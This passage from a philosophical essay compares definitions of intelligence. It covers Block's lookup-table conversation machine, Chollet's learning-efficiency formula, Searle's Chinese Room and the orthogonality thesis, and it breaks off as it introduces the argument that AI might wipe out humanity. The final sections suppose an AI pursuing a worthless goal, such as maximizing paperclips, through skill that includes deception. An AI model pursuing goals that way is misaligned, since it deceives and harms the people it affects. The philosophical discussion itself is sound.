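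Choi's definition sharply separates storing answers from working them out, which neither Tegmark's definition nor the Legg–Hutter measure does, but it classifies some cases oddly. An adder, a circuit that adds two numbers of a fixed length, needs about twice as many parts to handle numbers twice as long. Its density therefore stays constant, and Choi concludes that it computes addition without knowing it. Under the same definition, a program that gives the same answers does know addition. But the program also needs more working memory for longer numbers, so part of the difference comes from Choi's choice to leave working memory out of C.

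By the formula alone, a one-line program that repeats whatever we type into it would also have unlimited density. Choi makes intelligence relative to a domain, such as arithmetic or chess, so this program would count as intelligent only at copying. That seems acceptable, but it means we can't tell from the number alone whether a system can do anything difficult.

The definition still involves goals. Choi applies it to domains where we can specify what a correct answer is, and giving correct answers is a goal in Tegmark's sense. Choi adds the condition that the system must reach this goal by a method that also works for problems whose answers nobody has stored.

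## Thought experiments about success without intelligence

Choi's multiplication table gives the right answers without multiplying anything. In 1981 Ned Block took this idea much further by describing a machine that could converse as well as a person but, in his view, had no intelligence. If he is right, a definition of intelligence based only on success includes things that are not intelligent. Critics can raise the same objection with thermostats, natural selection, markets and people who have merely become rich.

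### A machine with every conversation on file

Block was criticising the test that Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person in separate rooms, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One weakness is that some judges are easy to fool. Block was a referee at a restricted version of the test in Boston in 1991, where five of the ten judges took a simple program for a human. The program was a version of ELIZA, which looks for key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA finds "father" on its list and asks what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

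To avoid depending on the judge, Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, considered a stricter definition. On this definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. His machine has that capacity. Its programmers build it for a test that lasts an hour, and because nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite. They proceed as follows:

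1. They list everything the judge could type first, including nonsense.
2. Under each of these messages they write one sensible reply. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine what Block's Aunt Bubbles would say if her strange nephew brought her in to answer questions. Under "Explain general relativity" they might put "Ask my nephew, he's the professor."
3. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, and write one reply to each message that fits the whole conversation so far. If the judge types a string of x's and y's, Aunt Bubbles might mention that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.
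4. They carry on until every branch of this tree fills the hour.

During the test, the machine finds the judge's message in the tree, prints the reply below it, and waits for the next message. It does as well as Aunt Bubbles would. If the judge teaches it a card game, it can seem to learn the rules, because the programmers foresaw the lesson and every question that might follow. But Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a jukebox", since the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. Philosophers have nicknamed the machine Blockhead.

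Block argues that the same method would work for a whole robot. Suppose its eyes work like film cameras and send its computer pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them the robot could receive in a lifetime. In principle, programmers could list every sequence and store a suitable action for each.

### A table larger than the universe

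A keyboard with 30 symbols can produce 30^100, or about 10^148, different strings of 100 characters, which is roughly the length of one sentence. Estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe run from about 10^78 to 10^80, so even if every atom could store a whole string, only about one string in 10^68 would fit.

Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation is much larger. His admittedly arbitrary assumptions are that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. The tree needs only one reply to each message, so it is smaller than a list of all possible conversations. If the judge types half the sentences, only those 50 multiply the number of branches, and the total falls to 10^750.

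Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" simply means "able to converse sensibly", then an unintelligent machine that converses sensibly should be as impossible as a married bachelor, whatever the laws of physics. A machine that we can describe without contradiction is therefore enough to refute the definition. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have captured the concept of intelligence, but it is weaker against someone who offers a definition because they expect it to be useful in science. Block answers that nobody had given a reason to expect the conversational definition to be useful.

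In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws a different lesson from the table. If two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious, a finite table could contain every such exchange, so in principle a program could pass the test. Anyone who says that no computer could pass has to argue that every successful program would need an impossible amount of time or memory. The table would, because each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 30, but there may be much more compact programs.

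Aaronson also reports that critics of Searle agreed that a giant table would understand nothing, but called it a philosophical fiction. They argued that a *compact* program that passed the test would be different, because we could explain how it managed in so little space only by supposing that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument very interesting but is reluctant to conclude that compactness determines whether a program has a mind.

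We can accept the argument about evidence without going that far. Block's machine would be too large to fit inside the universe, so anything real that holds long and varied conversations must be working out at least some of its replies. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) uses the same reasoning to show that the human mind is not a lookup table. The reasoning also applies to a language model, whose trillion or so adjustable numbers could not hold 10^148 strings.

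### Whether Block is the chauvinist

Block agrees that it would be chauvinist to deny that a machine is intelligent merely because it doesn't process information as we do. One might accuse him of doing this himself, but he says it is not his argument. This time his Martians write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, though their minds differ from ours as if two engineers had made different design choices. For instance, one engineer might build a machine that reasons directly in English, and another might build one that first translates English into a logical language with simpler rules. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent because of such a difference.

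He objects that the lookup-table machine's particular way of working is unintelligent. We can rule out one way of producing behaviour without insisting that all intelligent behaviour is produced in the same way. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he can't say much more. He compares his position to rejecting a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive, which we could do without a better definition.

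This is a fair answer to the charge of chauvinism. Block names a property that matters, though rather vaguely, and it has nothing to do with carbon. He expects that if people ever build an intelligent machine, they will do so by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he says its intelligence would be its own and not its designers'. But his argument depends on readers sharing his judgement about the table, and he offers little to persuade those who don't.

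### Whether the fault shows in the machine's behaviour

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent, but for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism and that, for the purposes of psychology, "there may be chaos inside", a view he attributes to Ludwig Wittgenstein.

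For this to be right, the machine must at some point behave differently from an intelligent person. Block discusses two possible differences. First, a machine whose replies were recorded last year can't discuss this week's news, but neither could an intelligent person who had spent years on a desert island. Second, the machine runs out of replies when the hour is up, while a person can go on talking. Block answers that people's lives also end, and that programmers could in principle make a table to match any finite lifetime.

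A critic might reply that a person with unlimited memory and patience could go on forever. Block welcomes this reply because it separates a person's ability to use language from their memory and motivation, which requires claims about internal processes that a behaviourist can't use. So Block seems to win the argument about a perfect table of the right length. Ben-Yami's position is more plausible for any table that someone could build, because a judge would soon ask a question the programmers had not foreseen.

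### What the machine means for Tegmark's definition

Tegmark gives speaking as an example of a goal that people accomplish to different degrees, and Block's machine accomplishes it very well. By the goal definition, then, the machine is very intelligent and the robot version is as intelligent as a person, but Block thinks neither has any intelligence.

Tegmark might credit the ability to the programmers, but Block's machine would work just as well if they were all dead. Block adds that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. Crediting other people would work for another of Block's examples, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He is certain to score one point out of two, either from a win and a loss or from two draws. But if either grandmaster goes home, Jones has no moves to copy,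 so he is only passing on their ability, much as a two-way radio passes on sensible remarks.

So the machine counts against Tegmark's definition as a description of what people mean by "intelligent", at least for readers who share Block's judgement. It doesn't count against a stipulated meaning. It counts only a little against an explication, because a strange result about a machine that cannot exist is acceptable if the definition is useful for machines that can. Tegmark can also give the kind of reason that Block found missing from other people's definitions. His definition helps us think about what machines might do, and a robot that was hunting someone would still be a threat to them even if it worked like a jukebox inside.

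### Thermostats and complexity

Whether a thermostat has a goal depends partly on who is explaining it, as Sutton accepted. If it does, we still have to ask whether the goal is complex.

In a 2008 blog post called *Optimization*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to put numbers on this kind of question. We count the possible outcomes that are at least as good for the system as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the more impressive the result. Each halving of the fraction counts as one bit, so a one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits. If a room would otherwise be equally likely to be at any of 32 temperatures, and a thermostat keeps it at one of the best two, the fraction is one in 16, or 4 bits. If one in 10^15 grammatical sentences is meaningful, as in Block's rough figures, producing a meaningful sentence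 is worth about 50 bits.

However, rare outcomes are not always hard to achieve. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, gives the example of printing ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code would do it. Far more strings would encode a pleasant song, so composing one is worth fewer bits even though it is much harder. Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy because we immediately see the short program that does it. It would be harder than the song for a system that could only guess at random. That is true, but it means the bits measure how rare success is, whereas most people who call a goal complex also mean that it is hard to work out how to reach it.

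Either way, the thermostat is not a serious problem for Tegmark. He accepts that ability comes in degrees, and crediting a thermostat with a very small amount of intelligence is no stranger than saying a feather has some weight. Block's machine is a better counterexample because it counts as highly intelligent under the goal definition.

### Natural selection, markets and companies

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains, so the word "complex" in Tegmark's definition of intelligence doesn't exclude it. Whether it has goals in his sense depends on what we want to explain. The mechanism has a short causal explanation: organisms vary, they inherit traits, and some leave more offspring than others. But to explain why a moth looks like bark, it is far easier to say that the resemblance hides it from birds than to trace which of its ancestors were eaten. Sometimes there is no goal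 to find. *Optimization* describes three versions of a gene, where A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, so the population cycles among them and we can't say which outcome it is heading for.

It is too easy to ascribe a goal to a market. If a market sends grain to whoever pays most, we can say that it is extremely good at serving people with money, or rather bad at feeding the hungry. One reader objected to Yudkowsky that we could explain almost any behaviour as the pursuit of *some* goal. Yudkowsky answered that ascribing a goal has to help us make predictions in advance. This requirement excludes goals that we invent after seeing the result, but many markets still meet it, since people successfully predict that goods will go where prices are higher.

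A company, such as an aircraft maker, is an even clearer example. It has a stated goal, plans how to reach it, and builds something that no single employee could build. If intelligence is the ability to accomplish complex goals, the company is intelligent, perhaps more so than any of its staff.

Perhaps the definition should include these cases. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet notes that markets, companies and evolution all fit the broad definitions that researchers accept. He thinks the only reason we don't call them intelligent is that they aren't human-like enough. Similarly, he says, people hardly notice intelligence in an animal until it uses tools or does something else that reminds them of themselves. Excluding a company only because it isn't human-like would be the kind of chauvinism that Tegmark wanted to avoid.

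We might have other reasons to hesitate to call a company or natural selection intelligent. A company's employees supply its intelligence, and we may not want to count it twice. Natural selection gets its results by trying enormous numbers of variants and losing most of them. Yudkowsky calls evolution "stupid by human standards" for this reason, though he accepts that nobody can yet build a butterfly.

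### The person with ten billion dollars

Political office, like the ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, lets a person achieve far more without becoming any smarter. As *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues, a president is powerful because millions of people accept the government's authority, not because the president is so good at scheming.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* revises the definition by dividing achievement by resources used. The idea came from Yudkowsky, who defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Unspent money doesn't affect this ratio, but spending money can lower it even when the person achieves more. Suppose a person used to achieve 20 bits of optimisation with $1,000, and now achieves 40 bits by spending all of a $10 billion gift. The ratio falls from 0.02 bits per dollar to 0.000000004, so by this measure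 the gift has made the person five million times less intelligent.

Dividing by power also gives very small devices high scores. If our thermostat's electronics run on a thousandth of a watt, the thermostat achieves 4,000 bits per watt, while a person who writes one meaningful sentence with a 17-watt brain achieves about 3.

Yudkowsky soon conceded that dividing by resources is "not a very good measure". The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that economics might offer something better, since economists routinely measure productivity. But they usually rely on market prices to compare inputs, and Yudkowsky objected that somebody has to decide what things are worth. A society with foolish investors will misprice things. We also can't use market prices to measure how intelligent the whole economy is, because the economy sets those prices.

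He settled for the weaker rule of comparing systems that have the same resources. Like Tegmark's rule for the chess and Go programs, it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. It handles the billionaire well, because the person would get the same results from the same money before and after the gift. It also ranks natural selection below human engineers. Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and perhaps 10^44 experiments, and he is confident that engineers with as much time and as many trials would do overwhelmingly better. But the rule doesn't rank a person above a thermostat at every budget, because a brain running on a thousandth of a watt would do nothing.

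The rule also seems to deal with Block's machine. A table that had to fit into the memory of a human brain would fail within a sentence or two, while a person can keep up the conversation for the whole hour. Another reader of *Optimization* remarks that trying every possibility is usually the best method if we ignore the resources it requires. Block's programmers do much the same when they write a reply to every possible message.

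Block had already considered a repair of this kind, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett put to him in 1978. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources required. Block makes two objections. First, the definition gives up the idea that only behaviour matters, because it sets a condition, if a minimal one, on what happens inside the system. Second, it is ambiguous about whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only put it off for long enough. A cleverly compressed table might meet the weaker requirement, while human beings might fail the stronger one, because our methods may also work only on problems of modest size.

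The first objection doesn't threaten Tegmark's view much, because he isn't defending behaviourism, although his definition would become somewhat less simple. The second is a problem for a rule that sorts systems into intelligent and unintelligent. It matters less if we are comparing amounts of intelligence, since then we only have to say that the person needs far less memory than the table.

### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

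Chollet considers a much smaller version of Block's machine. If an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to each possible question, nobody thinks the chatbot is intelligent. All the intelligence was in the engineer, who could have solved many other problems in the same way. Chollet calls this "buying" skill with prior knowledge. Developers can also "buy" skill with data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, with the right action for each, and treat any new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could master the game, but it would still be useless at anything else.

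Chollet therefore separates skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it had to start with, how much experience it needed, and how far it had to go beyond that experience. For each task, his formula multiplies the value of the task and the skill the system reaches by

GD / (P + E)

where P is prior knowledge, E is experience and GD is generalisation difficulty. It averages the result over the ways training might go, and then over all the tasks in question.

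All three quantities are fractions of the shortest program that solves the task, so they are related to Kolmogorov complexity. P is the part of that program that the system's initial state accounts for. E is the relevant new information that training makes available, and it includes information again if the system fails to absorb it the first time. GD is the part still missing when we combine the initial system with the shortest program that perfectly fits the training examples.

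Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. This program is longer than the rule but handles unexpected cases better.

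In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Learner A starts with 100 of those bits, gets 500 from training, and has to work out the remaining 400 itself. Learner B starts with 600, gets 300 from training, and has to work out only 100.

| | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Learner B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

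A is six times as intelligent as B at this task, though a test of skill alone would score them equally. Block's machine has all 1,000 bits from the start, so its P is 1 and its GD is 0. It therefore scores zero, as Block thinks it should.

Chollet's formula also has some odd results. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 gets no credit, because the simplest rule that fits the examples also gives the next number, so the generalisation difficulty is zero. Legg and Hutter's measure would reward this kind of guess. Chollet admits that his definition of generalisation difficulty may seem counter-intuitive, but says that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than summarising the past.

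A bigger worry is that Chollet's definition leaves out too much. Many people will accept that Deep Blue scores close to zero, since its engineers supplied nearly everything it needed. But suppose an injury left a doctor unable to learn anything new, though she could still diagnose every disease she had ever studied. By Chollet's definition she would have lost her intelligence, while most of us would probably say she had lost only part of it. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, offers a sensible compromise. He doubts that efficient learning is all we ordinarily mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one manifestation of intelligence.

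Chollet offers his definition as a useful target for research, not as the "one true" definition. Nobody can compute its formula exactly, so he designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to approximate it. He also restricts the definition to tasks that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is more specialised than it feels. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He therefore sees no sense in a universal scale like Legg and Hutter's.

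Chollet's restriction to human tasks isn't carbon chauvinism, since a silicon system can learn those tasks and he allows that very different kinds of intelligence could exist. But if we used his human-centred score to define intelligence in general, an alien that was brilliant only at tasks we don't care about would score zero, which would be chauvinism in Block's sense.

### What the repairs do and don't fix

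| Case | Goal definition alone | Comparison at equal resources | Chollet's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table machine | Very intelligent | Far below a person | Zero |
| Thermostat | A tiny amount at most | Depends on the budget | Zero, because it learns nothing |
| Natural selection | Very intelligent, where it has a goal | Below human engineers | Probably very low |
| Company | Very intelligent | Depends on whether staff count as resources | Depends on whether hiring an expert counts as prior knowledge |
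| New billionaire | More intelligent than before | No change | No change, if everyone has the same money for each task |

Chollet's formula has no term for money, so the last result holds only if we treat a person's budget as part of the task. It also leaves out computing time and energy, though Chollet says others could add them. A system that learned from very few examples by running an enormous search would therefore score well on his formula but badly in a comparison where every system had the same resources.

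Neither repair excludes another machine that Block describes, a robot whose computer starts with the position and speed of every particle in your body and calculates how they would move in response to whatever the robot sees and hears. The robot behaves exactly as you would. Unlike the table, it doesn't grow exponentially, because simulating a decade instead of an hour only means solving the same equations more times. It would also learn whatever you would learn from the same experience, so Chollet's formula gives it at least as high a score as yours, unless we count the laws of physics in its program as extra prior knowledge.

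Block thinks that when this machine simulates you doing philosophy, it is only computing the paths of particles. He concedes that his argument for this is just a sketch. The claim is much less obvious than his verdict on the lookup table, because the machine works out its replies instead of looking up ones written in advance. Anyone who agrees with him has to say what the machine lacks, and it can't be achievement or learning, since the machine matches you in both. The usual candidates are understanding, the subject of Searle's Chinese Room, and consciousness.

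## Understanding, consciousness and the choice of goals

### A man who answers questions in Chinese

Block objected to one kind of program, the lookup table. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no program is enough for understanding. He was attacking strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program also explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. On that view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, computers only simulate thought, which is useful in the way that simulating the weather is.

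His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it. People will answer that he didn't, and Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it had a representation of what people know about restaurants.

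Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand:

1. Someone locks him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are squiggles to him.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first batch by their shapes alone.
3. He receives a third batch, with more rules, which tell him what characters to hand back.
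4. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program, and what he hands back they call answers.
5. In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and to an outside observer he answers those equally well. But he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything that a computer gets from running the program, so he concludes that the computer understands nothing either. He grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he understands no Chinese at all, and his argument depends only on such clear cases.

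Searle's room is harder to deal with than Block's lookup table. The table is absurdly large and learns nothing, so a definition that takes account of resources or learning can exclude it. The room's rules can be as compact as we like and could include rules for revising the rules. Such a room could do well on Chollet's formula, and Searle would still say that it understood nothing.

### The whole room, and a room inside a robot

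According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the characters, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argues that the system can't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

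That last step doesn't follow, because a part of a person can deal with something that the person knows nothing about. Part of your brain uses the slightly different images in your two eyes to work out how far away a cup is, and you may know nothing about the geometry. So we can't settle whether the memorised system understands Chinese by asking the man, though this doesn't show that it does.

Searle also considers a version of the reply with two subsystems in the man's head, one for English and one for Chinese. He says they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He accuses his opponents of begging the question, since their only reason for crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers. The accusation is partly fair, but he is open to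 the same charge. The Chinese subsystem would give sensible answers if someone asked in Chinese what a hamburger was, what it was made of and why a burned one might annoy a customer. The two sides disagree about whether giving such answers is a way of knowing what the word refers to.

His other objection is that the reply would count far too many things as understanding. At some level of description the stomach processes information too, so it would also understand something. McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle answers that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or confident, and that a thermostat can have no such beliefs. If a theory implies that thermostats and livers have minds, he argues, it can't explain how minds differ from them. This is Block's charge of liberalism. It works well against the thermostat but less well against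 the room, which, unlike a stomach, can answer questions about a story, such as whether the man ate the hamburger.

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer that only shuffles symbols understands nothing, so they imagine putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle again imagines himself in the computer's place. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera and some that he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still follows the same sort of rules. He also points out that defenders of this reply give up the original claim that the program alone is enough for understanding, because they also require causal connections with the world.

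Ma and Narayanan would count those connections as grounding, so on their account the robot has something that Schank's program lacked. The man inside doesn't notice it because he sees only the characters. The robot reply therefore works only if the systems reply does. If the test is whether the man understands, adding a camera makes no difference, and if that isn't the test, we can't infer anything about the robot from his ignorance.

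### What brains have and programs lack

Searle was not a carbon chauvinist. He thought that we are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with neurons sufficiently like ours could think too. He also thought a mind might be possible with a different chemistry. He said it is an empirical question whether Martians made of different stuff have minds, just as it is whether anything other than chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis.

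He denies that anything understands *solely* because it runs the right program. He calls what is missing intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers. He thinks brains produce intentionality through their particular biology, and that anything else that produced it would need causal powers equal to the brain's. A program has no causal powers of its own, except to bring about its next step when a machine runs it. The same program could run on a system of water pipes. He says nobody expects milk from a computer simulation of lactation, and he thinks people expect a mind from a simulation only because they secretly believe that minds are independent of matter.

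Searle does not say what the causal powers are, as a fair case for a biological condition would have to. He names their effect, intentionality, and leaves its cause to future research. The comparison with photosynthesis also obscures the difficulty of testing for understanding. A chemist who thinks a new compound can do chlorophyll's job can check whether it makes sugar. To check whether the Martians understand anything, we could only watch what they say and do, which Searle has told us is not enough, or look for something their brains have in common with ours. This shared feature would have to be more abstract than the chemistry, because the chemistry is different. It might be a physical property that silicon lacks, or a pattern of organisation that silicon can have.

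### Whether understanding is just another goal

Searle's Chinese room accomplishes the goal of answering questions about Chinese stories, so it is intelligent under the goal definition, at least in that narrow way. Searle could accept this, since he says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". He rejects the inference from ability to understanding, which Tegmark's definition doesn't have to make.

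Tegmark could answer, then, that intelligence doesn't need understanding. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes an endnote from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a similar approach. Bostrom thinks, against Searle, that a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality, but says this is irrelevant to his book, which is about what such a machine would cause. This approach is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that the goal definition includes the definition of intelligence *as* understanding.

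The other answer is that understanding is itself an ability. We usually say that a pupil understands fractions if she can add them in unfamiliar problems, explain why the method works and spot a mistake in someone else's sum. If understanding consists only of such abilities, a room that had comparable abilities in Chinese would understand Chinese. Searle would reply that this confuses simulating understanding with duplicating it.

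Tegmark suggests that understanding is one of the complex goals someone might have, which could mean either of two things. If the goal is to pass every test of understanding, the room accomplishes it, though people who side with Searle will say that it has accomplished something other than understanding. If the goal is to really understand, in whatever sense the man in the room understands English, then the goal definition can distinguish understanding from passing the tests. The man might want to understand Chinese, and he fails at that even though he succeeds at answering the questions. A native speaker who was otherwise his equal would be better than him at one goal and worse at none, so by the rule for comparing programs the native speaker would be more intelligent.

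This second reading is the better one for Tegmark, but it makes understanding count for very little, since understanding becomes one goal on a long list and a system that failed at it could make up for it by achieving others. People who think that understanding is essential to intelligence mean that without it the other successes don't count, and no list of goals can express that. The second reading also makes part of a system's intelligence impossible to observe, which doesn't fit well with Tegmark's idea that we recognise goals by looking at behaviour.

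### Doing a language model's sums by hand

Searle said that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's program and would apply to any computer simulation of human mental life. It should therefore apply to a language model. Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, so people do not write its rules one by one, but a person could still run the finished model by doing the arithmetic without knowing what the numbers stand for.

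If producing one word requires a single multiplication for each of a trillion numbers, and the man does one every ten seconds, he would need more than 300,000 years to finish the first word. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about what is possible in principle. But the story is persuasive largely because we can imagine being the man with his rule book, and we can't really imagine spending 300,000 years on one word. Our confidence that nothing in such a process could amount to understanding is therefore less reliable than our confidence about a man with a few sheets of paper.

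Two accounts from 2026 suggest what else we might look for. Ma and Narayanan's account rules out a model that has only predicted text. Choi's requires only a general method that keeps working for new cases. By that test, a rule book of fixed length that could answer an unlimited variety of questions about stories would count as knowing the subject, regardless of who used it.

These accounts disagree about the text-only model because one requires contact with a world and the other requires generality. Both have the advantage that we can check a particular system against them. Neither would persuade Searle, since a man could follow the rules of a model that acts, or of one with a general method, and understand no more than before. The accounts help identify machines with abilities that normally go with understanding in people. Someone who thinks understanding is more than those abilities will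 require something else, most likely experience.

### Why Tegmark keeps consciousness out

Since Tegmark defines consciousness separately, a system could by his definitions be extremely intelligent and feel nothing. His main reason for separating the two is the practical one behind his driverless car example, which he also applies to superintelligent machines. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Müller and Cannon quote, also leaves open whether a system has experiences, though he adds that experience might matter greatly for some moral questions.

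Separating intelligence from consciousness also lets researchers study intelligence, which is the easier of the two to measure. A psychologist can test whether a rat or a program has learned a maze, but there is no agreed way to measure whether either is conscious. If intelligence required consciousness by definition, we couldn't say whether a chess program had any intelligence until somebody found a way to measure consciousness. For a long time, consciousness was barely a respectable subject. Tegmark reports that the Nobel laureate Francis Crick warned the neuroscientist Christof Koch not to work on it until he had a permanent job, and that a 1989 dictionary of psychology said nothing worth reading had been written about it.

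This is a good reason for using two words, but it doesn't show that one can actually exist without the other. Perhaps every system above a certain level of ability is conscious, because the processing that produces the ability also produces experience. The definitions rightly leave this open.

### The case that real intelligence involves experience

The opposing view can start from the Chinese Room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle links understanding to consciousness. Anyone who accepts this link and thinks real intelligence requires understanding will conclude that it also requires consciousness.

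Each link is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject the connection between understanding and consciousness can hold that running a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be conscious, as an animal is, without understanding any language. Seth doubts that ordinary computers can be conscious but allows that they can be intelligent.

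The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Students often feel that they follow a proof on the board and then find that they can't do the first exercise. We say that they didn't understand it, because we go by what they can do. Other people feel lost and still get everything right. The Chinese room makes it tempting to connect understanding with consciousness because the man in the room relies on his own experience. He knows that he doesn't understand Chinese because reading it is nothing like reading English, and his report is decisive if understanding is a kind of experience.

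A more modest claim is that some abilities need experience. Tegmark's robot could make an excellent dinner without ever having tasted anything, if it measured salt and acidity with sensors and had learned what people enjoy. It would fail only at goals that consist in having an experience, such as enjoying the dinner itself. As with understanding, the goal definition can count this as one more thing the robot can't do. But it seems strange to call this a lack of *intelligence*, since a person who loses the sense of taste has lost something valuable but is no less clever. Here the definition probably does better by leaving experience out.

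### Intelligence and moral status

If intelligence and consciousness are separate, a machine's intelligence doesn't by itself show that we owe it anything. An aircraft company counts as highly intelligent under the goal definition, but hardly anyone thinks that closing it down wrongs the company itself, rather than its employees. Tegmark thinks experience is what matters morally. He says a universe containing only unconscious machines, however brilliant, could have no meaning or anything else of ethical relevance. If he is right, it is very important to know which intelligent systems are conscious, and we can't find that out by testing their abilities.

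By the same reasoning, things that aren't very intelligent can still have moral status. A newborn baby accomplishes few complex goals but can certainly suffer. If moral status depended on intelligence, a chess program might have a stronger claim on us than the baby, which is a good reason not to use intelligence as the test.

Someone might disagree with Tegmark about experience and hold that a system with lasting goals of its own has interests, and that frustrating those interests is wrong even if the system feels nothing. On that view intelligence could matter morally without consciousness, but only in a system with goals of its own, which the dinner robot lacks. A high level of ability may also be *evidence* of consciousness, for instance if the machine reaches that level by working very much as a conscious brain does. This claim about how minds work needs support from research.

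Tegmark admits that the practical questions are hard even if we know which systems are conscious. He asks whether it should be illegal to terminate a conscious program, and whether we would then have to restrict the creation of such programs to prevent a digital population explosion. Mind Matters, in the article that accuses him of not taking machine suffering seriously, suggests that pain "would be easy enough to leave out". That would be true if we knew what produces pain, but an engineer who doesn't know what makes a system conscious can't be sure whether it can feel pain.

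### Brilliant pursuit of a worthless goal

Intelligence, defined as the ability to accomplish complex goals, does not depend on whether those goals are worthwhile. Many worthless goals are complex. For example, turning as much of the world as possible into paperclips would take extraordinary skill in engineering, finance and deception.

Bostrom generalized this independence into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. Müller and Cannon take the "more or less" to allow for paradoxical cases, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

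Tegmark mentions chess programs that compete to lose by forcing the opponent to capture their pieces. Such a program must look ahead and anticipate replies just as an ordinary chess program does, and nobody would call it stupid just because its goal is to lose.

Tegmark finds the orthogonality thesis reasonable because it seems to follow from his definition of intelligence. Part of it does follow, since a bad goal can't lower intelligence if intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals of any kind. But a definition can't establish which minds are possible, let alone which ones people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the thesis as a claim about what is possible from a stronger claim about what AI we should expect, and criticizes people for defending the first and then relying on the second. Bostrom's examples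 support the first. He observes that a member of a social species may care about loyalty, reputation and people who don't do their share, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them. These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee decent motives, but not how often the two will go together.

In ordinary English we would probably call the paperclip enthusiast clever but not wise. If wisdom is separate from intelligence, the goal definition has left nothing out here, but some philosophers think the two aren't so separate.

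### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon look at how the orthogonality thesis figures in the standard argument that AI might wipe us out:

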